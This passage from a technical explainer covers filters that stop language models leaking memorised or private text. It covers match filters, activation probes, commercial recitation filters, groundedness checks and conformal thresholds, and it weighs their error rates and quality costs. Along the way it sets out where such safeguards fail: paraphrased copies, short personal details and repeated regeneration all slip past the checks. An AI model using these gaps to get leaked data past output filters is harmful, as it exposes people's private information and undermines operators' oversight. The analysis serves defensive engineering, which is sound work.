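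To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 28,000 *New York Times* articles and, separately, on 10,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They gave each model the first 200 tokens of an article and compared its continuation with the real one. The table gives the longest string that any response copied from the article it was continuing.

| Method | *New York Times* | CNN and *Daily Mail* |
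|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 characters | 314 characters |
| Instruction not to copy | 542 characters | 575 characters |
| R-CAD | 291 characters | 218 characters |
| MemFree | 73 characters | 164 characters |
| BloomScrub | 54 characters | 50 characters |

R-CAD (reversed context-aware decoding) retrieves a relevant passage from the protected collection and lowers the probability of any token that the passage makes more likely. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, it did better than BloomScrub on a combination of eight similarity measures, but its longest copy was over four times as long as BloomScrub's. So a method can reduce copying on average and still occasionally let through a long passage. Each figure in the table comes from a single worst response, so chance may explain some of the differences, including the increase from 314 to 575 characters after the instruction not to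 copy.

The researchers also counted how many responses contained a long quotation from anywhere in the collection. Without protection, about 20% of responses contained a quotation longer than 100 characters. With BloomScrub, the share was 0.0% for the *New York Times* and 0.1% for the other collection. Quotations longer than 50 characters remained in 10.9% and 5.6% of responses, respectively, and allowing it to refuse reduced both figures to zero. Without the list of copied strings, the rewriting model left quotations this long in 16.8% and 12.1% of responses.

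Many of the remaining quotations contained long names. "Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", for example, has more than 50 characters, and no rewriting model can sensibly rephrase it. If BloomScrub limited quotations to 50 characters and had the option to refuse, it would reject an otherwise original answer that included the church's full name.

BloomScrub changed whole sentences, while MemFree mostly changed single tokens, so MemFree's output stayed much closer to the original articles. In one weather report, MemFree removed the ending of "forecasted", left a stray space and kept most of the text as it was. BloomScrub also answered questions about the articles slightly more accurately.

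The guarantee covers only exact quotations. Zhang and colleagues describe protection against paraphrased copying as an open problem. The rewriting step is designed to keep the facts in a response, which suits news but not private details. If a model reproduces a ticket with a customer's address, BloomScrub may rephrase the complaint and keep the address. A phone number is shorter than the 25-character strings the filter matches, so it can be detected only if the model also copies the words around it.

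*Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits how far a model's output can depart from what a second, "safe" model would probably write, so it needs no comparison with protected text. The safe model is trained only on text with permissive licences. The user sets a total budget for departures, and the program divides it among the tokens. A memorised passage should use up the budget quickly, because most of its tokens have a low probability under the safe model, but a short private detail may still fit within it. Across six pairs of models, the method removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the main model and the safe one.

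### Probes on a model's internal activations

A filter could also examine how the model produced the text. As a model computes each token, it generates many intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. To build one that detects memorisation, developers collect activations from passages they know the model has memorised and from passages it has not, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart.

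In *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering*, Patel and Wang (2024) found that such probes detected regurgitation better than classifiers that examined only the text, in a wide range of tests on material unlike the probes' training examples. The probes also needed fewer examples and parameters. Patel and Wang built a filter that discards and regenerates any response the probe flags. Like retroactive censoring, this could leave the user without an answer if the model is nearly certain to produce a memorised passage.

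A probe doesn't need a copy of the training data after training, and because it doesn't compare strings, changing the punctuation doesn't necessarily affect it. But it needs access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a model through another company's service normally can't add one.

Probe accuracy seems to vary between models. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) measured how well a probe's scores separated memorised sequences from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best results were 0.81 for Qwen3 0.6B and 0.93 for Llama 3.2 1B. Both models are very small, and the paper cautions that a stable result on one kind of text does not show that the probe will work on another.

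Even a score of 0.93 may be too low for a filter, because leaks are rare. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a leak, and a probe catches 90% of leaks but wrongly flags 5% of other responses. Out of 10,000 responses, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 500. An operator could use such a probe to choose responses for a slower check, but not to block them outright.

Small tests can also make a probe look better than it is. Some researchers reverse a probe's verdicts if it is wrong more than half the time, since an attacker could do the same. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) calculates that this raises the average measured accuracy of a probe that has learnt nothing from 50% to 65.6% with seven test sequences, and to 57.2% with thirty.

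### Filters in commercial products

The companies that sell match filters designed them mainly to address copyright and software licence issues. Their manuals describe what the filters compare and what happens after a match, but give no error rates.

GitHub introduced Copilot's filter in June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the filter let developers block suggestions with at least 150 characters that matched public code, ignoring spacing. GitHub now says the filter compares the suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with an index of all public repositories on its site. It says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

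Customers can block matching code or allow it with references, which link to the public files and name any licence found. Some Copilot products cannot block matches, so they show references instead. GitHub encourages customers to use the filter by promising protection from legal claims to those who turn it on, and it has extended this promise to the use of references.

The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub updates it only every few months. If a company fine-tuned a coding model on its own private code and the model repeated that code to an outsider, this filter would not find a match. A match also does not prove that the model memorised the code, because the index is not a record of the training data and programmers often write the same short routines independently.

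Google's Gemini models have a citation filter that can stop a response partway through. According to *Safety and content filters*, a page of Google's cloud manual, the service then deletes the text of the response and gives the reason as "RECITATION". The filter also adds a link when Gemini quotes a web page at length. The page does not state how long a match has to be to trigger the filter. This filter appears to have interrupted Gemini 2.5 Pro when Ahmed and colleagues extracted *Harry Potter*.

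Gemini has a separate filter for sensitive personal information, which customers can't adjust. This filter is better suited to preventing privacy leaks because it looks for a type of content rather than a match with known text. According to the manual, content filters sometimes block harmless material and miss harmful material.

Shao (2024), a Microsoft employee, reports that Microsoft released its protected-material detection for general use in September 2024, after a preview that began in November 2023. The limits depend on the type of text. Microsoft counts more than 11 words of a song's lyrics as harmful, but allows up to 200 characters from a news article. For recipes, it allows lists of ingredients and basic instructions, but not 40 characters of a cook's personal anecdotes. The limit for news also covers passages that are "substantially similar" to an article, so the service should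 catch some near-copies that an exact filter would miss.

The service's coverage is narrow. Its category for selected web content contains only the medical site WebMD, and none of its text categories covers novels. Going by these categories, the service would not flag a response that recited a chapter of *Harry Potter*.

Customers can have the service block a match or only report it. For code, a report includes an example citation, which Microsoft strongly recommends showing to the user. Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, customers whose applications generate code must use the code filter to qualify for the company's copyright protection. Those who choose reports over blocking must comply with any licence cited.

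A filter's visible refusals can themselves reveal what was in the training data, as *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) demonstrated.

### Reports of blocked documents

On Google's developer forums, several people have reported that Gemini's recitation filter blocked work on their own documents:

- Daniel, in *finishReason*, describes an assistant that summarises contracts, leases and police reports for the people who upload them. The filter repeatedly cut off its answers. In one case, the input was about 256,000 tokens long and the response stopped after 347. The empty reply also caused an error in the developer's software.
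- In *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, a user reports asking about personal files stored with Google and getting the same refusal every time for the same question.
- Halas, in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, was translating a website and found that the sources Gemini cited for the supposed copying were pages of that same site. A reply on the forum said that there was no way to turn the behaviour off.
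- *Encountering the finishReason* comes from a developer who was extracting text from documents with the owner's permission. For some of the blocked responses, Gemini gave a link to the same text on the open web.

These individual complaints don't measure how often the filter makes mistakes. People whose documents go through without trouble have no reason to post, and nobody on the forum verified who owned the documents.

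A plausible explanation for the reports is that public web pages can contain the same text as a user's document, either because the user published it or because contracts and leases share standard clauses. The filter would then block responses in which the model had only copied a clause from the user's file. These would be false positives, because such a copy is not a leak.

A filter meant only to stop leaks could avoid this by ignoring any match that also appears in the supplied context, as Khaderi and colleagues did when they counted leaked email addresses. Google may have good reasons not to do so, since a user could paste in someone else's article and ask for a copy, and the copyright owner could object to that copy regardless of where the model got the text.

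### One answer, two filters

The shoe shop's assistant leaked three pieces of the shop's old tickets, and the groundedness check caught only the sentence with Daniel Okafor's name and address. The shop owns the tickets, so it could also build a match filter from them. Suppose that this filter flags any exact quotation of at least 50 characters and that the tickets store names and addresses in separate fields.

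The sentence about money finding its way home has 59 characters, so the filter flags it. "Chin up, and give those tired feet a rest!" has only 42 and passes. With a limit of 25 characters, the filter would flag both, but it would also flag more stock phrases. At either limit, the filter would miss Daniel Okafor's name and address, because they have only 13 and 12 characters and the assistant put them into a new sentence. With the lower limit, the two filters would catch all three leaks together, but not separately.

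The shop could also search responses for each customer's name, address and phone number. This would catch short details in any sentence, but common names would cause false positives, and the filter would have to store the details it protects.

The table compares the main designs with a groundedness check.

| Filter | Reference text | Access needed | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
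| MemFree | 10-grams from the training data | Token probabilities, and the training data to build the filter | Exact copies of ten or more tokens | Copies with small changes, short private details |
| BloomScrub | 25-character strings from a protected collection | The response, the collection to build the filter, and a rewriting model | Exact quotations above a set length | Paraphrases, short private details, works outside the collection |
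| Activation probe | None during use, but examples of memorised text for training | The model's activations | Text whose activations resemble those of known memorised passages | Memorised text unlike the training examples |
| Copilot's filter | Public code on GitHub | A Copilot product that can block matches | Matches of about 150 characters | Private code, recent code, rewritten code |
| Gemini's recitation filter | Existing material, including web pages | None, since Google runs it | Some long quotations | Some long copies, including most of a novel in one study |
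| Microsoft's protected-material detection | Lyrics, news, recipes, WebMD pages and GitHub code | The response | Matches above the limit for each type of text | Novels, private details, code added after April 6, 2023 |
| Groundedness check | The documents supplied for the response | The response and the documents | Unsupported claims, including many leaked private details | Copied wording that the documents support, text without claims, some short details |

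## What filtering costs in response quality

Any filter that stops leaks also blocks some responses that contain no leaks. The user may lose a correct answer or get one with important details missing. The text may read badly because the system has cut or swapped words, and it may take longer to arrive. The system may also refuse more requests. Researchers measure these losses separately because a method can avoid one by causing another, as when a chatbot avoids giving incomplete answers by refusing every request.

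### Actions on a flagged response

In the shoe shop's answer about the split boots, the groundedness check flagged two of the five sentences: the one with Daniel Okafor's address and the invented promise of a refund within three working days. The 30-day rule, which the customer needed, was correct. The shop could set up its system to react in any of five ways:

| Action | What the customer receives | Main loss |
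|---|---|---|
| Block | A standard message in place of the whole answer | Correct answers (here, the 30-day rule) |
| Delete the flagged claims | The other three sentences | Completeness, sometimes fluency |
| Rewrite | An edited answer without the address or the promise | Speed, possibly accuracy |
| Regenerate | A new answer to the same question | Speed |
| Abstain | A statement that the assistant can't answer | Willingness to answer |

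A system that blocks discards the whole answer if part of it fails the groundedness check, while a system that abstains withholds an answer only when no supported content remains. The two may look the same to the customer.

Deleting claims usually keeps the most correct text, but claims can depend on each other. Suppose the assistant writes "You can return worn shoes. This applies only to faulty pairs." If the check wrongly flags the second sentence, deleting it turns a true answer into a false one. A rewriting model could repair such gaps, but it takes time and may add errors, so the check has to run again on the new version. The rewriting model also needs instructions that fit the problem. BloomScrub, for instance, rewrites copied wording but may leave a customer's address in place.

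Regenerating a response until one passes the check can let leaks through. Suppose a prompt makes the model leak every time, in slightly different words, and the check catches 80% of these leaks. A single attempt gets past the check 20% of the time. If the system makes up to five attempts and the check's mistakes are independent, the chance that a leak gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Allowing only one or two new attempts before abstaining is therefore safer.

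### The price of stopping one more leak

As with activation probes, most of the responses that a groundedness check stops will contain no leak. In an example with invented figures, an assistant gives 100,000 responses, and 100 of them contain a leak. With a lenient threshold, the check catches 80% of the leaks and flags 5% of the other responses, so it stops 80 leaks and 4,995 leak-free responses. With a strict threshold, it catches 95% of the leaks and flags 15% of the other responses, so it stops 95 leaks and 14,985 leak-free responses. The strict threshold therefore stops 15 more leaks but also 9,990 more leak-free responses, or 666 for each extra leak.

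That looks like a poor bargain, but the calculation treats every response without a leak as a good one. Some of them contain inventions, which the operator wants to remove anyway. Others contain correct general knowledge that happens not to be in the documents. Suppose the flagged responses divide like this:

| Responses stopped | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
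| With a leak | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| With an invention | 4,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Correct | 995 | 7,985 | 6,990 |

The lenient threshold looks good, since it removes 4,080 bad responses and only 995 correct ones. Tightening it removes another 3,015 bad responses but also 6,990 correct ones, so 466 correct responses are lost for each extra leak removed.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each outcome does. If L is the harm from a leak, I the harm from an invention and G the harm from losing a correct response, the strict threshold is better when

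15L + 3,000I > 6,990G

If an invention does as much harm as losing a correct response, the strict threshold is justified only when a leak does more than 266 times that harm. If an invention does twice as much harm as losing a correct response, the figure falls to 66 times. A hospital might reasonably judge that leaking a patient record does more harm than either figure requires, but a shop would not judge the leak of an old marketing slogan that harmful.

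The lenient threshold can also perform worse, depending on the mix of responses it flags. If the other 4,995 flagged responses were 995 invented answers and 4,000 correct ones, it would remove almost four correct responses for every bad one.

In practice, the mix of factual errors and reasonable syntheses among unsupported sentences varies widely. Most of the sentences that Stolfo inspected were factually wrong, but most of those that researchers inspected in the test on Canadian case law were reasonable syntheses. An operator can estimate the mix by reading a random sample of flagged responses. A sample of 200 would provide little information about leaks, because it would contain only about three (1.6% of the flags at the lenient threshold are leaks). It would also not show how many leaks the check missed.

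The number of other responses removed per extra leak caught also depends on the leak rate. If 1,000 of the 100,000 responses contained a leak, as might happen with a badly fine-tuned model, the strict threshold would remove 66 other responses for each extra leak it caught, instead of 666.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Operators usually choose a threshold by trying several. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, offer a way to calculate it from the error rate the operator is willing to accept. Their method, conformal factuality, deletes the least certain claims from an answer. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to limit how often a system makes mistakes. When the aim is to remove unsupported claims, it works as follows:

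1. The operator collects n questions similar to those the system will receive. The model answers them, and a program divides the answers into claims.
2. A checker scores every claim, and a person or another model labels it as supported or unsupported.
3. For each answer, the program records the highest score of any unsupported claim. Any threshold above this number would leave only supported claims in that answer.
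4. The program sorts the n numbers from lowest to highest. If the acceptable error rate is α, the threshold is the number in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In each new answer, the system deletes every claim that does not score above the threshold.

The method works because a new answer's number is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among the n existing ones. The chance that it is no higher than the number in position k is k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The system therefore removes every unsupported claim from at least 1 − α of answers on average.

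For example, with 30 labelled answers and a 95% target, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 29.45, so k is 30 and the threshold is the highest of the 30 numbers. A single unsupported claim with an unusually high score then makes the system delete much of every future answer. With a 90% target, k is 28, and the two highest numbers don't affect the threshold. With a 97% target, k is 31, more than the number of labelled answers, so the system can meet the target only by deleting everything.

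The guarantee holds on average over all questions, not for each individual answer. It also doesn't limit how much text the filter removes, because an empty answer contains no unsupported claims and counts as a success.

The guarantee does little against leaks because leaks are rare. A 95% target allows unsupported claims in 5% of answers. If one answer in a thousand contains a leak, every leak could fall within that 5%. An operator could count only leaks as errors, but then the system would already meet a 99.9% target without a filter. To guarantee 99.99%, the operator would need at least 9,999 labelled answers.

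Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, without source documents, using 50 questions from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims as true or false themselves. To score a claim, they generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim. Filtering short biographies raised the share without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%, but it deleted about half of the claims. To raise the share by about 15 percentage points on the other two datasets, the filter needed to delete only about a quarter of the claims in answers to search questions and a tenth of the steps in solutions to maths problems. One filtered biography of a Canadian journalist still read well and described the person's career, but it no longer included the date and place of birth or a claim about award nominations.

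This scoring method works well for invented claims, which tend to change from one answer to the next. It would probably work badly for leaks, since a firmly memorised phone number could appear in all five extra answers and get a high score. A filter against leaks should score a claim by comparing it with the documents.

### Conformal filtering in RAG systems

Two studies by Rehman and Yeh (2026) used documents in the score. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested systems that search up to three times before answering. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* then let the model decide when to search again. Both studies took 60 questions from each of three datasets, set the threshold on 30, tested it on the other 30, and averaged the results over 100 different splits of the same questions.

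The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. An answer remains if at least one of its claims passes the filter.

| Target | Natural Questions: answers remaining | Fully supported among them | TriviaQA: answers remaining | Fully supported among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65.3% | 100% | 85.3% |
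| 80% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 84.5% | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 89.1% | 51.2% | 95.6% |

A moderate target of 80% worked fairly well on Natural Questions. Without a filter, 100 questions would produce about 65 fully supported answers and 35 faulty ones. With the 80% target, they would produce about 62 fully supported answers, 17 faulty ones and 21 empty ones. With a 95% target, only about 15 fully supported and 2 faulty answers would remain, so the filter would have emptied at least 50 fully supported answers. The remaining answers may also be much shorter, since only 10.7% of the claims survived.

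The headline figure in the earlier study can be misleading because it counts emptied answers as fully supported. On Natural Questions, 96.4% of GPT-4o mini's answers counted as fully supported at the 95% target, but the filter had emptied about nine in ten answers, and only 71.7% of the rest were fully supported. At the 80% target, 64.6% of answers remained, and 70.3% of those were fully supported. The stricter target therefore removed most of the answers without making the rest much more reliable. The 71.7% is imprecise because only about three answers remained in each test on average.

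The scoring method may cause part of the loss in quality. Rehman and Yeh scored each claim by multiplying the passage's similarity to the search query by the claim's similarity to the passage, a method from a 2025 study. A false claim about the right subject can be very similar to a passage that doesn't support it. If such a claim gets a high score, the threshold must be set even higher to remove it, which also removes many true claims. In both studies, the model that wrote the answers also labelled their claims, which could make the labels too favourable.

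*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for filtering claims. The models received a suitable source text for every question, so poor retrieval could not affect the results. A small entailment model that compared each claim with the whole source did as well as or better than larger language models that rated the claims. The paper reports that the small model used over 100 times less computation. Its estimates for a single pass imply about 30 times less, and the larger figure may include the five ratings that the language models gave each claim. But even the best scores kept few of the true claims at high factuality targets.

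The guarantee also requires the labelled answers to resemble the ones the system will later filter. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a small Qwen model, the results sometimes fell below the target, especially in maths. Reliability also fell sharply when they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled answers restored it, but the filter removed every claim from many more answers. A company that fine-tunes its model again, or whose customers start asking different questions, would therefore have to label new answers and recalculate the threshold.

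Using conformal prediction to choose documents has a similar weakness. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used it to select retrieved passages before the model wrote its answer. This improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets, but the method's guarantee did not hold in general because it depended on how the retriever worked.

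### The cost of preventing copied text

Match filters and related methods have different side effects. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark, CoTaEval, to measure them. It tests whether a model can avoid reproducing a protected text while retaining the facts in it, which copyright does not protect.

In the test of memorised text, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on news articles. They then gave it the openings of protected articles and compared its continuations with the originals, using eight measures of similarity. The main result is a win rate, which is the chance that a method produces text less similar to the original than another randomly chosen method does, on a random article and measure. It ranks the methods but does not show how often the model leaked. The researchers also asked questions about the protected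 articles and about other news, and scored the answers by the words they shared with the correct ones. MT-Bench is a general test of conversation, scored out of 10.

| Method | Win rate | Questions on protected articles | Questions on other news | MT-Bench | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| Instruction not to copy | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
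| Random noise in token scores | 28.9% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| Best unlearning method | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 | 2.4 | 1.00 |

None of these methods did well on every measure. MemFree preserved most of the model's knowledge and slowed it by only 6%, but its win rate was barely better than with no protection. It stops exact copies, while most of the similarity measures also count near-copies. Unlearning, which retrains the model to forget particular texts, reduced copying the most, but it lowered the scores on both sets of news questions by at least 30% and nearly halved the MT-Bench score. Noise made the model almost useless for questions about the news.

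R-CAD's only drawback appears to be lower speed, but its knowledge scores are based on the assumption that it stays inactive while the model answers questions. When the researchers made it retrieve the relevant protected article for every question, the score on protected articles fell from 40.5 to 5.7. An average over all requests can therefore hide a severe loss on the few requests where a filter acts.

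The simple instruction worked surprisingly well, although the model still sometimes reproduced long passages. How well it worked also depended on the model and on where the text came from. In another test, Wei and colleagues put the protected article in the prompt of Llama 2 70B Chat. The instruction had a win rate of only 28.4%, while MemFree reached 62.8% and lowered the score on protected articles from 59.5 to 51.4. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

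Some later methods reportedly cause smaller losses in quality. *SCOPE*, which acts on the model's internal representations of meaning, raised the win rate from 8.7% to 53.2%. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at 63.5, though stronger settings began to reduce the model's usefulness. This win rate isn't comparable with those in the table, because a win rate depends on which methods are compared.

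The effect on response quality also depends on the sequence length the operator chooses to block. *Anchored Decoding* compares its own method with MemFree set to block sequences of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 tokens. Blocking shorter sequences should stop more copying, but three tokens may cover only two or three words, so the filter would also interfere with many ordinary phrases.

### Privacy filters in agents with a memory

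Two studies from October 2026 measured the drawbacks of privacy protection in AI agents that remember earlier conversations. The private details came from stored information about users rather than training data, so the results are only indirect evidence about training data leakage.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, wrote 288 artificial cases in which several harmless conversations together reveal something sensitive. In one case, the conversations show that the user is repaying rent arrears at a particular centre on a particular date. The user later asks for a message about changing a payment date, which the agent can write without mentioning the arrears. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers gave the service, the place and the date and linked them to the user.

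The researchers tested several protections on six memory systems, using a small Qwen model to write the answers. The table gives the results for one system, A-Mem.

| Protection | Cases with a disclosure | Tasks completed | Answers with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 7.2% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 13.2% | 20.2% | 2.6% |
| Masking personal details in the memory | 0.0% | 5.2% | 26.9% |
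| Supplying only one stored record | 0.0% | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| Filter on the finished answer | 0.0% | 27.8% | 7.9% |

The filter was a larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which was given the task, the recipient and what the recipient was allowed to learn. It could keep an answer, delete exact pieces of it, or replace it with a refusal if nothing useful would remain, but it could not rewrite anything. Across the six memory systems, it cut the number of answers with a full disclosure from 546 to 5.

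The filter increased the number of completed tasks because 84 of the 288 tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details, which the filter deletes. Completion of these tasks rose from 21.4% to 54.8%. On the other 204 tasks, completion fell from 13.6% to 12.0%, a change small enough to be chance, and refusals rose from 10.4% to 13.3%. The average helpfulness score hardly changed. The filter therefore seems to have made the agent slightly less willing to answer, with no clear loss in the quality of its answers.

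The loss was probably small because the filter had a list of what the recipient may learn. A groundedness check has no such list, so it can't spare harmless details as precisely. The small model failed most tasks even without a filter, which makes further damage hard to detect. GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the three models that judged the results, so it could have favoured its own edits.

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) examined how private information builds up in an agent's memory. The researchers simulated 300 users based on US census records, each with 24 personal attributes such as age, income and health insurance. After each user had 80 conversations with a support agent, they measured how many attributes a language model could correctly infer from the agent's records.

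Using the memory improved the agent's answers but also led users to reveal more. About 38% of its responses mentioned something about the user from an earlier conversation, and users often confirmed it or added details.

The filters in this study screened users' messages before the agent saw them. One rejected any message that stated or confirmed an attribute, and a stricter one also rejected messages that only gave a clue. Both reduced how much the records revealed, but they also made the agent's answers worse. With the stricter filter, quality fell to about the level of an agent without a memory. Anonymizing users' messages also eliminated nearly all of the gain in coherence, meaning how well the agent's answers followed on from earlier conversations.

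Instructing the agent not to state, assume or ask to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them worked better. The agent then revealed about as little as it did without a memory, while staying just as helpful and keeping most of the gain in coherence.

In both studies, removing information before the model wrote its answer lowered response quality because the model sometimes needed that information. Clearing the conversation history to reduce leaks of training data has a similar drawback. Protections that acted on the answer itself did less damage. An instruction may be less effective against training-data leaks, though, because nothing marks a phone number from the weights as private, whereas details from an agent's memory can be identified by their source.

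### Tasks that suit a strict check

A strict groundedness check works best when the documents should contain the whole answer. If a customer asks a bank about its fees, the assistant has no good reason to add anything that isn't in the price list. An unsupported sentence is probably an invention or a leak, and the user loses little if the system deletes it. If the check removes a supported sentence by mistake, the assistant can show the relevant part of the price list instead. The same applies to questions about a returns policy, opening hours or the terms of an insurance contract.

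The check is less suitable when a good answer combines the documents with reasoning or outside knowledge. A lawyer who asks how several judgments fit together wants conclusions that no single judgment states. A patient who asks about a discharge letter may need an explanation of a medical term the letter leaves undefined. For these questions, the operator could use a more lenient threshold and delete or label unsupported sentences instead of blocking the whole answer. If the main worry is leaked personal details, a separate filter for names, addresses and phone numbers can be strict while the groundedness check stays lenient.

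For open questions, a strict groundedness check removes much of what the user wanted. The loss is even clearer in creative writing, because almost every sentence of a new story is unsupported by design. A match filter suits these tasks better, since it flags a recited chapter but should not flag an original one.

An assistant that handles several kinds of request could filter each kind differently. For example, it could apply a strict check when the retriever finds a relevant policy and a match filter when the user asks for a poem. The system would have to classify each request correctly. If it mistakes a question about an account for general conversation, it will skip the check most likely to catch a leaked customer record.

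### Running both kinds of filter

A groundedness check and a match filter largely catch different leaks, so adding a match filter can stop fewer leak-free responses per extra leak caught than making the groundedness check stricter. In the invented example, the lenient groundedness threshold stops 80 of the 100 leaks. Suppose a match filter catches 10 of the remaining 20, mostly copied sentences that the documents support, and flags 1% of the 99,900 leak-free responses. It would stop at most 999 more leak-free responses, or about 100 per extra leak caught, compared with 666 for tightening the groundedness threshold.

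The result depends on how much the two filters overlap. If the match filter caught only one leak that the groundedness check had missed, it would remove up to 999 other responses to stop that leak. Operators should therefore measure how many leaks each filter catches that the other misses, because their separate catch rates don't show this.

Among responses that don't leak training data, a match filter is also likely to stop a different mix than a groundedness check does. Many of those that a groundedness check stops contain invented claims, so removing them has some benefit. A match filter is more likely to stop responses that contain standard phrases, long names or quotations from the user's own documents, as some Gemini users have complained. Ignoring matches that also appear in the supplied context would let many of the quotations through.

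The order of the filters matters when the system rewrites text. Rephrasing a copied sentence may change a fact, so the groundedness check should run afterward. But correcting an unsupported claim may introduce wording copied from the model's training data, so the match filter should then run again. The simplest way to avoid an endless loop is to allow one rewrite, run both filters on the result, and delete or withhold whatever still fails.

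Running two filters also takes more time. The user waits for the slower one, usually the groundedness check, if they run at the same time, and for both if they run one after the other. Streaming makes the delay more noticeable. A match filter like MemFree can check each token as the model produces it, but a groundedness check needs at least a complete claim. The system must hold back each sentence until the check has finished, or risk showing the user a leaked address before deleting it.
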